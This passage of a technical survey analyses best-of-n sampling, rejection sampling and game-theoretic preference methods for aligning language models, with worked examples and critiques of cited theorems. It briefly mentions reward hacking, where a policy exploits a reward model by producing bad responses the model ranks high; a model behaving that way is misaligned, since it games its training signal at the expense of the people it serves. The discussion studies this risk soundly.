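3. Go through the candidates and accept each with probability exp((r̂(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest score still in the pool. Remove accepted responses, update r_max, and repeat until eight have passed.
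4. Pair up the eight, let the preference model label the better one in each pair, and train on the pairs.

Replacing the true maximum with the best of 64 candidates avoids the problem with r_max, but the accepted responses then follow the tilted policy only in the limit of infinitely many candidates. With 64, the estimate of r_max is usually too low, and responses better than any in the pool cannot appear.

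With a very large β, every candidate passes, so RSO trains on ordinary samples. As β falls to zero, the procedure accepts the top-scoring candidate, removes it, accepts the next, and so on until it has selected the eight best of 64. This is the top-k selection that alignment papers call rejection sampling, and with a single acceptance it is best-of-64. Liu and colleagues object that selection at β = 0 relies entirely on the reward model, and recommend a larger β when the reward model is less reliable.

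Of the four values of β tried on summaries of Reddit posts (0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5), 0.5 gave the highest win rate. The judge was the same preference model that had selected the data, so this result provides little evidence about reward hacking. A human evaluation provides stronger evidence. Raters who saw a summary from each of three training methods preferred the RSO model's 48% of the time, against 21% for DPO and 10% for a model trained on pairs of unselected samples.

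It's less clear that the tilted target caused the improvement. A larger language model judged summaries from RSO training better than the human-written references 71.9% of the time, compared with 68.5% when the eight candidates were ordinary samples. But training on all 64 ordinary samples, ranked in a knockout tournament, reached 71.1%. Using more of the candidates and ranking them more thoroughly therefore produced most of the gain without rejection sampling.

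### How many draws an approximation needs

The largest importance weight determines how many draws exact sampling needs, even if the responses with that weight have little probability under the target. Block and Polyanskiy ask the more practical question of how many draws are necessary if the output may differ from the target by a small total variation distance ε. They allow any rule for choosing one of the n draws.

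The density-ratio cap of n applies to every such rule, and not only to best-of-n, because none can return a response that isn't among the draws. Any target probability above that cap is out of reach. The E_M-divergence adds up the excess:

E_M(q ‖ p) = Σ max(0, q(y) − M·p(y)).

With M = 2, only C exceeds the cap in the example, by 0.529 − 0.4 = 0.129. So no way of choosing between two draws can come within 0.129 of the tilted policy. (The same quantity reappears in bounds on win rate.)

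Block and Polyanskiy show that a truncated form of rejection sampling comes close to this limit. The method sets a cap M, removes from the target every response whose weight exceeds M, runs ordinary rejection sampling on the rest, and returns a random draw if none is accepted. About M·log(1/ε) draws make failure unlikely, so the remaining error is the target probability removed by the cap. This error can be large. In the example, a cap of 2 removes C and with it 53% of the target probability.

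A gentler rule accepts y with probability min(1, w(y)/M). It can still return C, though it under-represents it, and its error conditional on acceptance is at most E_M. With the same cap of 2, the error is 0.07. The choice between the two rules matters less for general rates, because the probability mass that the harsher rule drops at cap M is at most twice the E-divergence at cap M/2.

The number of draws then depends on what one knows about the target:

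- If one knows only the chi-squared divergence, the number is proportional to χ²/ε, up to logarithmic factors.
- If one knows only the KL divergence, it grows exponentially in KL/ε.
- If one knows only the total variation distance, no number is enough in general, because the target may include responses that the proposal never produces.

These rates are essentially the best possible in the worst case. The proof uses a target that gives probability 2ε to an event that has probability ε/n under the proposal. The event occurs in n draws with probability at most ε, so at least half of the target's probability on that event is missing. Particular cases can need far fewer draws. In the running example with ε = 0.1, the chi-squared version of the theorem requires over 100 draws, while exact rejection sampling needs five.

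Developers usually monitor KL divergence, but targets at the same KL divergence from the reference policy can need very different numbers of draws. Phan and colleagues cite a theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018) that importance sampling typically needs about exp(KL) draws, which is about 20 for a target 3 nats away. Block and Polyanskiy's lower bound shows that some targets at the same distance need more than 1.6 million draws for ε = 0.1. The smaller number applies when the log weights cluster around their average, and the larger one when a small part of the target's probability is on responses that the reference policy almost never gives.

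### Why the cost is exponential

The weight exp(r̂/β)/Z is exponential in the reward, so lowering β can rapidly increase the number of draws needed. Suppose one response in a million scores 1 and all the others score 0. Exact rejection sampling needs about 21,600 draws per accepted response with β = 0.1, and nearly a million with β = 0.05. Lowering β further adds few draws, because M can't exceed one over the reference probability of the best responses, which is one million here.

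In the same case, how much approximation reduces the number of draws needed depends on β. At β = 0.1, the tilted policy gives the rare responses only 2% of its probability, so a single draw from the reference policy is within about 0.02 of it in total variation. At β = 0.05, it gives them 99.8%. Approximation doesn't help then, because almost all of the target's probability is on responses that the reference policy produces once in a million draws.

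Length has a similar effect. Suppose that an answer consists of eight independent parts, each like the running example, and that its reward is the sum of theirs. The weight of the whole answer is the product of the weights of the parts, so the measures of cost multiply too:

| Measure | One part | Eight parts |
|---|---|---|
| exp(KL), the typical cost | 1.4 | 13 |
| Coverage coefficient C | 1.75 | 87 |
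| Largest weight M, the cost of exact sampling | 2.65 | about 2,400 |

The three measures differ widely, but all grow exponentially with the number of parts. This growth comes from requiring every part of a long answer to improve as much as a short answer would, which means β must shrink as the length grows. For a fixed β, if a reward model scores whole answers between 0 and 1, M is at most e^(1/β) however long the answers are.

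Verdun and colleagues illustrate this for best-of-n with a model in which an answer has m independent parts and its reward is the average of their scores, each between 0 and 1. When m is large, this average varies little from one answer to the next, so the best of several answers usually scores only slightly above the mean. Raising the expected reward by g takes a number of draws that is exponential in m·g². With 100 parts, the expected gain from best-of-64 is at most about 0.14, and a gain of 0.3 would take at least tens of millions of draws.

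### Selecting block by block

Selecting each part separately removes the exponential growth. If each part passes or fails with equal probability, choosing the best of four at every step brings the average score from 0.5 to 0.94, whatever the number of parts. Soft best-of-n benefits as well. For the eight-part answer above, the convergence bound guarantees a total divergence of 0.1 nats with 60 candidates for each part, or 480 parts in all. Selecting among whole answers, it asks for about 820 candidates, or more than 6,500 parts. (This calculation uses C⁸ − 1 for the whole answer. Verdun and colleagues' printed formula for blocks has (C − 1)^m instead, which can't be right for independent parts, because it would make longer answers easier here.)

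As Verdun and colleagues acknowledge, real text doesn't fit this model. The words of an answer depend on one another, and a reward model usually scores only the finished text. The tilted policy for whole answers still has an exact token-by-token form. The probability of each next token is its reference probability times the average of exp(r̂/β) over the reference policy's possible completions from there, divided by a constant. Sampling this way keeps the weights at each step moderate, but it requires estimating that average, either by generating many completions or by training another model to predict it. Errors in the estimate accumulate over the length of the answer.

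Scoring also takes more compute because the reward model has to run at every step instead of once per candidate. This can be prohibitive if the reward model is itself a large language model. Verdun and colleagues suggest hybrids with blocks of varying length. They also see a natural use in mathematical reasoning, where process reward models are trained to score individual steps and so can supply a reward before the answer is complete.

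## Optimisation results: the objective that best-of-n solves

Best-of-n is exactly the tilted policy for a reward that depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses. At a fixed β, extra draws don't bring best-of-n closer to the tilted policy for the reward model's raw scores.

### The reward that best-of-n maximises

Without ties, F(y) is the probability that y beats a random response from the reference policy. Take log F(y) as the reward and set β = 1/(n − 1). The formula for the tilted policy then gives

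π_ref(y) · exp((n − 1) · log F(y))/Z = π_ref(y) · F(y)^(n−1)/Z.

For a random response from the reference policy, F is uniform between 0 and 1, so Z is the average of F^(n−1), which is 1/n. The result is n · F(y)^(n−1) · π_ref(y), the density of best-of-n. Because the tilted policy is the only maximiser of its objective, best-of-n is the only policy that maximises

E[log F(y)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)/(n − 1).

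Sessa and colleagues conclude that best-of-n solves an ordinary KL-regularised reinforcement-learning problem with a reshaped reward, and that n sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty coefficient is 1 for n = 2, 1/3 for n = 4 and 1/63 for n = 64.

Any policy π that gives every response some probability maximises a KL-regularised objective, because one can always choose β · log(π/π_ref) as the reward. This identity is informative only because its reward, log F, has a plain meaning and doesn't change with n.

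Log F penalises bad responses much more than it rewards good ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the median raises it by 3.9, while moving from the median to the top raises it by only 0.7. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this shape gives some protection against reward hacking. But this shape can only help against bad responses that the reward model ranks low, and reward hacking involves bad responses that the model ranks high.

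When responses can repeat, the reward needs a correction term, which lies between 0 and (log n)/(n − 1). In the three-response example at n = 4, the correction is 0 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.36 for C. Without it, the policy that maximises the objective would return C 48% of the time, whereas best-of-4 returns C 59% of the time. The correction depends on n, so changing n changes the reward as well as the weight on the KL penalty. If a model has a huge number of rare responses, the correction is nearly the same for almost all of them and has little effect, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change which policy is optimal.

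The identity also shows when best-of-n matches the tilted policy for the raw scores. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that, without ties, this happens only if the scores have the distribution

P(r̂ ≤ s) = exp((s − b)/(β(n − 1))) for s up to a maximum b.

Scores must therefore be densest just below a maximum and become exponentially rarer further down. The match is also very close for a finite set of equally likely responses with scores of this form. With 100 responses and n = 10, the two policies differ by about 0.00002 nats.

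### Win rate against KL divergence

Few developers set out to maximise the average of log F. Gui and colleagues use F itself, whose average is the win rate against the reference policy. The objective is then the win rate minus β times the KL divergence, and its maximiser tilts the reference policy by exp(F(y)/β). Since F is uniform under the reference policy, the results come out in closed form:

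- The normalising constant is Z = β · (e^(1/β) − 1).
- The win rate is W = 1/(1 − e^(−1/β)) − β.
- The KL divergence is W/β − log Z.

Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.636 and a win rate of 0.800. The optimal policy with the same KL divergence (β ≈ 0.203) has a win rate of 0.804. The gap in win rate is widest at n = 2, where the optimal policy reaches 0.676 and best-of-2 reaches 0.667. For larger n the gap shrinks roughly like 1/(2n³), to about 0.0001 at n = 16. So best-of-n is close to the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, as Gui and colleagues claim. The fixed-threshold rule has a win rate of only 0.735 at best-of-4's KL divergence.

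These formulas treat responses as a continuum, but best-of-n can also be near-optimal when there are only a few possible responses. In the three-response example, best-of-4 wins 0.773 of the time, and the best policy at the same KL divergence wins 0.774. With only two possible responses, best-of-n matches the best policy exactly, because at any given KL divergence only one policy favours the better response.

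The optimal policy returns a response from the bottom tenth of the reference distribution 0.47% of the time, compared with 0.01% for best-of-4, and one from the top tenth 39% of the time, compared with 34%. Someone who worries mainly about terrible answers might well prefer best-of-4, despite its slightly lower win rate. The optimal policy also has a density ratio of 4.95 for the best responses. Any rule for choosing among four draws has a ratio of at most 4, so none can reproduce the optimal policy exactly.

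### Expected reward for very long answers

Gui and colleagues analyse win rate, but *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* objects that developers usually maximise expected reward. The policy that maximises expected reward at a given KL divergence is the tilted policy for the raw scores. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-n approaches this policy in a particular limit.

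They make two strong assumptions. The model draws each of the m tokens in an answer (words or pieces of words) independently from the same distribution p, and the reward is the sum of a fixed score for each token. They also let the number of draws grow exponentially with the length of the answer, n = e^(mδ), where δ is the KL budget per token. As m grows, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the tilted policy with budget mδ, divided by m, goes to zero. The argument has four steps:

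1. Under these assumptions, the tilted policy changes the distribution of each token separately and in the same way.
2. The reward of an answer depends only on how often each token appears. By Sanov's theorem, a standard result on rare events, an answer with token frequencies t has a probability of roughly exp(−m · KL(t ‖ p)). Among e^(mδ) draws, one can therefore expect to find only frequencies with a KL divergence of at most about δ from p.
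3. Best-of-n picks the highest reward among these frequencies. The tilted token distribution solves the same maximisation problem, so the two policies have the same reward per token in the limit.
4. If a policy stays within the tilted policy's KL budget and its expected reward is within ε of the optimum, its KL divergence from the tilted policy is at most ε/β.

The last step holds without assuming long answers or independent tokens. In the comparison of win rates at n = 4, for example, ε is 0.004 and β is 0.203, so best-of-4 is only about 0.02 nats from the optimal policy.

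Yang and colleagues describe the divergence between best-of-n and the tilted policy as "vanishingly small", but the theorem establishes this only per token, and the total divergence can grow with answer length. If token scores are Gaussian, the total reward of an m-token answer varies by about √m under the tilted policy, but by an amount that doesn't grow with m under best-of-n. The total KL divergence then grows like half the logarithm of m. For long enough answers, one could tell the two policies apart by their scores, even though their average reward per token is nearly the same.

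The limit also requires an enormous number of draws. With a budget of 0.1 nats per token and a 500-token answer, n is about 5 × 10²¹. If n stays fixed while answers get longer, the budget per token falls to zero. Both policies in the theorem then barely differ from the reference policy per token, so we can conclude little about best-of-64 from it.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* removes the assumption of independent tokens. It proves the same per-token result when each token depends on a limited stretch of earlier text (the model's memory) and the reward is a sum over neighbouring stretches. This is more realistic, but the answer must still be much longer than the memory, and a modern model's memory usually covers its whole answer. The additive reward also suits a penalty on repetition better than a judgement of whether an argument is correct.

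Yang and colleagues also compared the two policies numerically in a setting without long answers. They generated random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes and found a KL divergence between the policies of at most 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats. The first result probably depends heavily on the reward, which was the log of a random probability. If the random probabilities come from normalising uniform random numbers, the rewards follow almost exactly the distribution for which best-of-n and the tilted policy coincide.

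Mroueh offers a bound for finite n. For rewards between −M and M and n = e^Δ, where Δ is the tilted policy's KL budget, the divergence between the two policies is at most

√(2π) · (M/β) · (e^(2M/β) − 1) · e^(−Δ/2).

Because β depends on Δ and falls as the budget grows, the last factor does not by itself show that the bound shrinks. The tilted policy's KL divergence is at most 2M/β and at most M²/(2β²). Substituting these limits shows that the bound is always more than ten times Δ, so it never establishes that the two policies are close.

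### The square root of the KL divergence

Mroueh's bound on the reward itself is much more useful. Suppose the scores under the reference policy have mean μ and tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. In symbols, the average of exp(t(r̂ − μ)) is at most exp(σ²t²/2) for every t. Then any policy π satisfies

E_π[r̂] − μ ≤ σ · √(2 · KL(π ‖ π_ref)).

The proof uses the fact that the KL-regularised objective never exceeds β · log Z. Under the tail assumption, β · log Z is at most μ + σ²/(2β), so the gain in reward is at most β · KL + σ²/(2β). This holds for every β, and choosing β = σ/√(2 · KL) gives the bound σ · √(2 · KL). For best-of-n, the gain is therefore at most σ · √(2(log n − (n − 1)/n)).

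Gaussian scores make a good test because the tilted policy reaches the bound exactly. Tilting shifts the mean of the scores without changing their spread. The table compares the tilted policy with best-of-n at the same KL divergence, with rewards in standard deviations above the reference mean.

| n | Reward, best-of-n | Reward, tilted policy (the bound) | Win rate, best-of-n | Win rate, tilted policy | Highest possible win rate |
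|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 0.622 | 0.667 | 0.670 | 0.676 |
| 4 | 1.029 | 1.128 | 0.800 | 0.787 | 0.804 |
| 16 | 1.766 | 1.916 | 0.941 | 0.912 | 0.941 |
| 64 | 2.344 | 2.520 | 0.985 | 0.963 | 0.985 |

Best-of-n gets between 91% and 93% of the greatest possible gain in reward. From n = 4 on, it has a higher win rate than the tilted policy, so each method does better on its own objective. At n = 2, the tilted policy does better on both. The table also applies to long answers with a fixed n if the reward is a sum over independent tokens, because the central limit theorem makes the total approximately Gaussian. In that case, longer answers don't eliminate the shortfall in reward.

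When scores have heavier tails than a Gaussian, the gain can exceed the square-root bound. Mroueh proves that for scores with roughly exponential tails, the bound has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence itself. If scores follow an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-64 gains 3.74, above the Gaussian bound of 2.52. Mroueh argues that the bound comes from the distribution of scores under the reference policy, so a better alignment algorithm can't raise it.

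*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* claims to disprove the square-root scaling. It gives an exact formula for the tilted policy's gain in reward:

β · [KL(π_β ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π_β)].

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. The formula follows from writing the log density ratio as r̂/β − log Z, averaging it under each policy and subtracting. In the three-response example with β = 1, the two divergences are 0.323 and 0.327, which add up to the gain of 0.650. For Gaussian scores the two divergences are equal, and the formula reduces to σ · √(2 · KL). The exact formula therefore shows that the gain doesn't follow a square-root law in general, but Mroueh's upper bound still holds.

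The gain also equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between a response's score and its density ratio, so the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence can be estimated without any training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* does this for a summarisation task and a safety task, using 10,000 samples per prompt. It measures the KL divergence of best-of-n with Beirami and colleagues' estimator. Best-of-n was close to the estimated limit for every n up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO, a related reinforcement-learning algorithm, were far below it, even after an extensive hyperparameter search.

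The comparison is less informative for the largest n. As β falls, the estimator puts nearly all its weight on the best of the 10,000 samples, so the estimated limit approaches the reward of best-of-10,000. The agreement at moderate n is better evidence, but a shortfall of 7% to 9%, as in the Gaussian case, could still look small on a plot.

### How much depends on the choice of objective

Like the formulas for KL divergence and win rate, these optimality results concern the reward model's own ranking and hold however bad it is.

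These optimality results depend on using KL divergence to measure distance. Under chi-squared divergence, the policy with the highest win rate has a density ratio that increases linearly with F, provided the budget is small enough to keep the ratio from falling below zero. Best-of-2 has a density ratio of 2F, so it is exactly optimal under chi-squared divergence, although under KL divergence best-of-n falls furthest short of the optimum at n = 2. If the density ratio is capped instead, the best policy samples only responses above a threshold value of F. Running best-of-n at deployment requires n draws per prompt, and neither divergence measures that computation.

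A KL budget can also be shared across many prompts, and how it is divided affects expected reward. Suppose the scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 on half the prompts and 1.5 on the other half. The tilted policy with a single β has nine times as much KL divergence on the second half, where it can gain more. Best-of-n has the same KL divergence on every prompt. Even a policy that was optimal on each prompt would gain about 11% less than the tilted policy with the same total KL divergence if it had to divide that total equally. This counts against best-of-n only if a one-point difference in score means the same thing on both kinds of prompt. For win rate, an equal division is optimal, because the trade-off with KL divergence is the same on every prompt.

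The reference policy is also only one possible opponent. At the same KL divergence as best-of-4, the policy that maximises win rate against the reference policy wins 80.4% of the time, barely more than best-of-4's 80.0%. In a direct comparison, it beats best-of-4 about 52.6% of the time. A response y beats a best-of-4 opponent with probability F(y)⁴, so a developer competing against best-of-4 would replace F with F⁴ in the objective and get a different optimal policy.

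## Deriving selection from games over preferences

The optimal policy depends on the choice of opponent. Game theory removes the need to choose one by defining the solution as a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

### Preferences without scores

For any two responses y and y′ to a prompt, a general preference model gives the probability P(y ≻ y′) that a randomly chosen person prefers y. The only requirement is that P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1, so a response has an even chance against itself. The model doesn't need scores, so it can represent cyclic preferences, which Bradley-Terry rewards can't.

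In the game, two players each choose a policy, the first to maximize the win rate W(π, π′) and the second to minimize it. With finitely many responses, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Because the game is symmetric, both players can use the same equilibrium policy, called the von Neumann winner, which no opponent beats more than half the time. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) cites Swamy and colleagues (2024) for this game in language-model alignment, and Munos and colleagues (2023) for a version that penalizes each player by β times the KL divergence of their policy from the reference policy.

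The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. It is the best win rate that any opponent gets against the policy, minus the policy's own worst win rate. The second number is one minus the first, so

gap(π) = 2 · max P(y ≻ π) − 1, with the maximum over all responses y,

where P(y ≻ π) is the win rate of response y against π. Checking single responses is enough, because an opponent who mixes several responses only gets an average of their win rates. A gap of 0.8 means that some response beats the policy 90% of the time.

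### Best-of-n when scores explain the preferences

Suppose that the players may choose only among n candidates drawn from the reference policy, and that Bradley-Terry scores explain the preferences. The top-scoring candidate y* is then a dominant strategy, which means that it does at least as well as any other candidate y against every opponent z. The proof takes two lines. Since r(y*) ≥ r(y), we have r(y*) − r(z) ≥ r(y) − r(z) for every z. Since σ is increasing,

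P(y* ≻ z) = σ(r(y*) − r(z)) ≥ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = P(y ≻ z).

Both players therefore choose y*, and without ties this is the only equilibrium. Drawing n candidates and playing the equilibrium among them is best-of-n. This is also why best-of-n ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Choosing y* is the equilibrium whether people prefer it to each other candidate 51% or 99% of the time.

The argument holds even when no Bradley-Terry scores fit the preferences. Suppose that people prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 90% of the time, but A to C only 60% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the first two numbers would imply that people prefer A to C nearly 99% of the time. A isn't dominant, since B does better than A against an opponent who plays C, but A is still the only equilibrium because it beats each rival, and therefore any other policy, more than half the time. Social-choice theorists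 call such a response a Condorcet winner. Best-of-n plays the equilibrium whenever the reward model gives its top score to the Condorcet winner among the candidates.

The game takes the n candidates as given. If the players could choose any response, and the rewards in the three-response example were true Bradley-Terry rewards, the equilibrium would be to return C every time. Best-of-4 isn't an equilibrium of that larger game, because C beats it 60.4% of the time, a duality gap of 0.21. With 16 draws the gap falls to 0.013. So this derivation justifies choosing the top-scoring candidate, but not sampling the candidates from the reference policy.

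### A cycle of three responses

Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each 90% of the time. A policy that always returns X loses to Z 90% of the time, so its duality gap is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Policies that always return Y or always return Z have the same gap. A policy that returns each response a third of the time has a gap of zero, because every response wins (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3 = 0.5 of its comparisons with that mixture.

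If labellers compared each pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry reward model would give all three responses the same score. Best-of-n with random tie-breaking would then behave like the reference policy, which might be harmless. But if labellers happened to compare X with Y twice as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted scores would be about 0.33 for X, 0 for Z and −0.33 for Y. With enough draws, best-of-n would nearly always return X, even though Z beats X 90% of the time. It would favour X only because the pairs were compared unequally often.

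How much this matters depends on how common cycles are. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. It also proves that if at least three labellers rank K responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as K grows. This holds whether the rankings are equally likely or have unequal weights within fixed bounds.

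A cycle among mediocre responses doesn't matter if one response, the Condorcet winner, beats all the others, so the probability that a Condorcet winner exists is more relevant here. Under the same assumptions, this probability shrinks roughly like 1/√K with three labellers and almost like 1/K with many.

Random rankings overstate how much people disagree, since most people prefer a correct answer to gibberish. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) found a Condorcet winner in at least 73.8% of its samples of 64 candidates, according to a learned preference model. Cycles among the top candidates therefore probably occur in a minority of cases, but often enough to matter.

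### Repeating best-of-n

Yang, Mei and colleagues reach a game from the other direction. They start with an algorithm that applies best-of-n again and again, and ask where it ends up:

1. Start with π₀ = π_ref.
2. In round t, form π_t⁽ⁿ⁾, the best-of-n policy whose candidates come from π_t.
3. Without mixing, use π_t⁽ⁿ⁾ as the next policy. With mixing, set π_{t+1} proportional to (π_t⁽ⁿ⁾)^a · π_t^b · π_ref^(1−a−b).
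4. Return to step 2.

The exponents are a = η/((1 + βη)(n − 1)) and b = (n − 1 − η)/((1 + βη)(n − 1)). The step size η must be at most n − 1, otherwise b is negative. Mixing pulls each new policy back towards the reference policy.

In the unmixed version, the numbers of draws multiply from round to round, so T exact rounds of best-of-n are the same as a single best-of-n^T. With n = 4 in the three-response example, C's probability is 59% after one round, 97% after two and over 99.9999% after three. In the limit, the policy returns only top-scoring responses.

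The game in question has an unusual payoff. A player who chooses π against an opponent's π′ receives

E[log F_π′(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π,

where F_π′(y) is the probability that a response from π′ scores no higher than y. This is the log-win-rate objective that best-of-n maximises, except that an opponent's policy has replaced the reference policy. *Faster WIND* proves that the unmixed algorithm converges to an equilibrium of this game with β = 0, and the mixed algorithm to an equilibrium with β > 0.

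When β = 0, being an equilibrium of this game is weak justification for a policy, because always returning the worst response, A, is also an equilibrium. Ties count as full wins in this payoff, so every response earns log 1 = 0 against an opponent who always returns A, and no reply does better than A itself. The unmixed limit is better justified because, as Yang, Mei and colleagues also show, it is an equilibrium of the ordinary win-rate game.

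### The fixed point of the mixed algorithm

Without repeated responses, π_t⁽ⁿ⁾ is proportional to F_t^(n−1) · π_t, where F_t is the distribution function of scores under π_t. Substituting this into step 3 gives

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t^(1/(1+βη)) · π_ref^(βη/(1+βη)) · F_t^(η/(1+βη)).

At a fixed point, π_{t+1} and π_t are the same policy π. Moving all powers of π to the left leaves π^(βη/(1+βη)), and raising both sides to the power (1 + βη)/(βη) gives

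π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · F_π(y)^(1/β).

The right-hand side is the tilted policy for the reward log F_π, so π is the best reply to itself, as an equilibrium requires. Both n and η no longer appear, so they affect only how the algorithm reaches the equilibrium.

When there are no ties, this equation can be solved by substituting best-of-m, for which F_π = F^m. The right-hand side becomes π_ref · F^(m/β), while the density of best-of-m is proportional to π_ref · F^(m−1). The two agree when β = m/(m − 1), so **best-of-m is its own best reply in the log-win-rate game at that β**, which is 2 for m = 2, 4/3 for m = 4 and 64/63 for m = 64. With β = 4/3, the mixed algorithm settles at best-of-4 whether its rounds use best-of-2 or best-of-64.

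Unlike the dominance argument, this one accounts for the whole best-of-n policy, including its dependence on the reference policy, but only for a payoff that few people would choose on its merits. The penalty is also weak for smaller β. As β falls towards 1, m grows without limit, and when β is 1 or less, the rounds keep pushing towards the highest scores without settling. If there are finitely many responses, the rounds can leave only the highest-scoring one.

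The convergence proof makes a small error. It assumes a finite set of responses, where samples can repeat, but uses the best-of-n formula for responses that never repeat. This doesn't change the limit without mixing, but the fixed point with mixing is only approximate for exact best-of-n, especially once the policy has concentrated on a few responses.

### How close this is to the ordinary win-rate game

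In the KL-penalised win-rate game, the equilibrium satisfies π ∝ π_ref · exp(P(y ≻ π)/β). If the higher-scoring response always wins, P(y ≻ π) equals F_π(y) without ties, so the two games differ only in whether a player collects F or log F. *Faster WIND* bounds the distance between their equilibria for small β. Let K be the number of possible responses, K* the number that tie for the top score, and p* the total reference probability of those top responses. The sum of the absolute differences in probability is at most

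4(K − K*) · exp(−p*/(4β)).

If some worse response is more likely than every top response under the reference policy, β must also be below a threshold, which is 0.055 in the three-response example. The bound goes to zero as β does, but it is very loose. In the example, it is 2.9 at β = 0.05, although the sum can never exceed 2 and both equilibria return C at least 99.98% of the time. Yang, Mei and colleagues tested the result on simulated problems with 100 equally likely responses and β between 0.01 and 0.1. The equilibria came close together as β fell, but the bound is above 300 throughout that range. With a million equally likely responses, the bound falls below 2 only when β is below about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

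Agreement at small β is also unsurprising, because the solutions to both games then put almost all their probability on the top-scoring response. At larger β, the solutions differ. With β = 4/3 and no ties, the log-win-rate equilibrium is best-of-4, which beats the reference policy 80% of the time, while the ordinary game's solution at the same β beats it only 56% of the time.

A fairer comparison gives both policies the same KL divergence. Lowering β to about 0.24 in the ordinary game moves its equilibrium as far from the reference policy as best-of-4. This equilibrium beats the reference policy 77.5% of the time, less often than best-of-4 does, but it beats best-of-4 itself 54.7% of the time. It does so by returning the very best responses up to 15 times as often as the reference policy, where best-of-4 can manage at most 4 times. The result is no accident. The equilibrium condition says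 that for any policy π,

W(π, π*) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ½ − β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref),

so no policy with the same KL divergence as the equilibrium π*, or less, can beat it more than half the time. In the ordinary game, then, best-of-n is a good policy that a rival on the same KL budget can beat.

The equilibrium of the ordinary game is also easier to compute. *Faster WIND* computes it with an algorithm called WIND (win rate dominance), which uses the mixed update above with exp(P(y ≻ π_t)) in place of F_t. If η is at most β, each round divides the bound on the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy by 1 + βη. When the algorithm trains a language model with an imperfect judge, the bound also includes a sampling error and a term 2δ/β, where δ is the judge's largest error on any pair. This term is 2 nats when δ and β are both 0.01.

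None of this covers cyclic preferences. Yang, Mei and colleagues describe their result as one for general preference models, but they build the preferences from a scalar reward. The response with the higher reward always wins, and equal rewards give a tie. Best-of-n needs a ranking like this to pick a winner, so it isn't clear what the repeated algorithm would do with X, Y and Z.

### Best-of-Nash

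Hosseini and colleagues keep the sampling step of best-of-n and replace the choice of the top score with an equilibrium. Their method, Best-of-Nash, uses a learned preference model P̂ in place of a reward model:

1. Draw n candidates from the reference policy.
2. Ask P̂ for the probability that yᵢ beats yⱼ for each pair, and use one minus this number for the reverse order.
3. Find the equilibrium of the game on these candidates by solving a linear program. Maximise v over weights w₁, …, wₙ that are non-negative and add up to one, subject to Σⱼ wⱼ · P̂(yⱼ ≻ yᵢ) ≥ v for every i.
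4. Return one candidate at random, with these weights as probabilities.

The constraint requires the mixture to win at least a fraction v of comparisons against each candidate, and the highest achievable v is always one half. If P̂ comes from Bradley-Terry scores without ties, the mixture puts all its weight on the top-scoring candidate, so the method reduces to best-of-n. For the 90% cycle, the method weights the candidates in the cycle equally.

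When preferences form an uneven cycle, the equilibrium can favor a response other than the one with the best average record. Suppose X beats Y 90% of the time, Y beats Z 60% of the time, and Z beats X 60% of the time. X has the best average record, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair would score it highest. But always returning X has a duality gap of 0.2, because Z beats it 60% of the time. The equilibrium returns Z two thirds of the time and X and Y one sixth of the time each.

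The guarantee depends on two quantities. The error ε is the root-mean-square difference between P̂ and the true preference probability P*, over pairs of independent draws from the reference policy. Universal coverage, C_uni, is the largest coverage coefficient that any policy has. The theorem is that, under the true preferences and against all possible responses, the duality gap of Best-of-Nash is at most

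3 · ε · C_uni, provided that n ≥ 4 · log(2/ε) · C_uni.

The proof has three parts:

- The weights form an equilibrium of the learned game, so no candidate in the sample beats the mixture more than half the time according to P̂.
- Replacing P̂ by P* changes a win rate by at most ε · C_uni. This follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, because ε is an average under the reference policy and C_uni limits how much more often two other policies can produce the pairs on which P̂ is wrong.
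- The strongest opponent may be a response outside the sample. With the stated number of draws this is unlikely enough to add at most ½ε² · C_uni to the opponent's win rate.

The opponent therefore wins at most ½ + ε · C_uni + ½ε² · C_uni of the time. Doubling this and subtracting one gives a gap below 3ε · C_uni.

### Ten equally likely responses

C_uni equals 1/p_min, where p_min is the reference probability of the least likely response. The coverage coefficient Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y) is at most 1/p_min because π_ref(y) ≥ p_min and π(y)² ≤ π(y). A policy that always returns the least likely response reaches this bound.

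With K = 10 equally likely responses, C_uni is 10. Suppose ε = 0.01, so the preference model is typically wrong by one percentage point. The theorem then guarantees a duality gap of at most 0.3, so no response beats the returned mixture more than 65% of the time. This guarantee requires 212 draws, or about 21 copies of each response.

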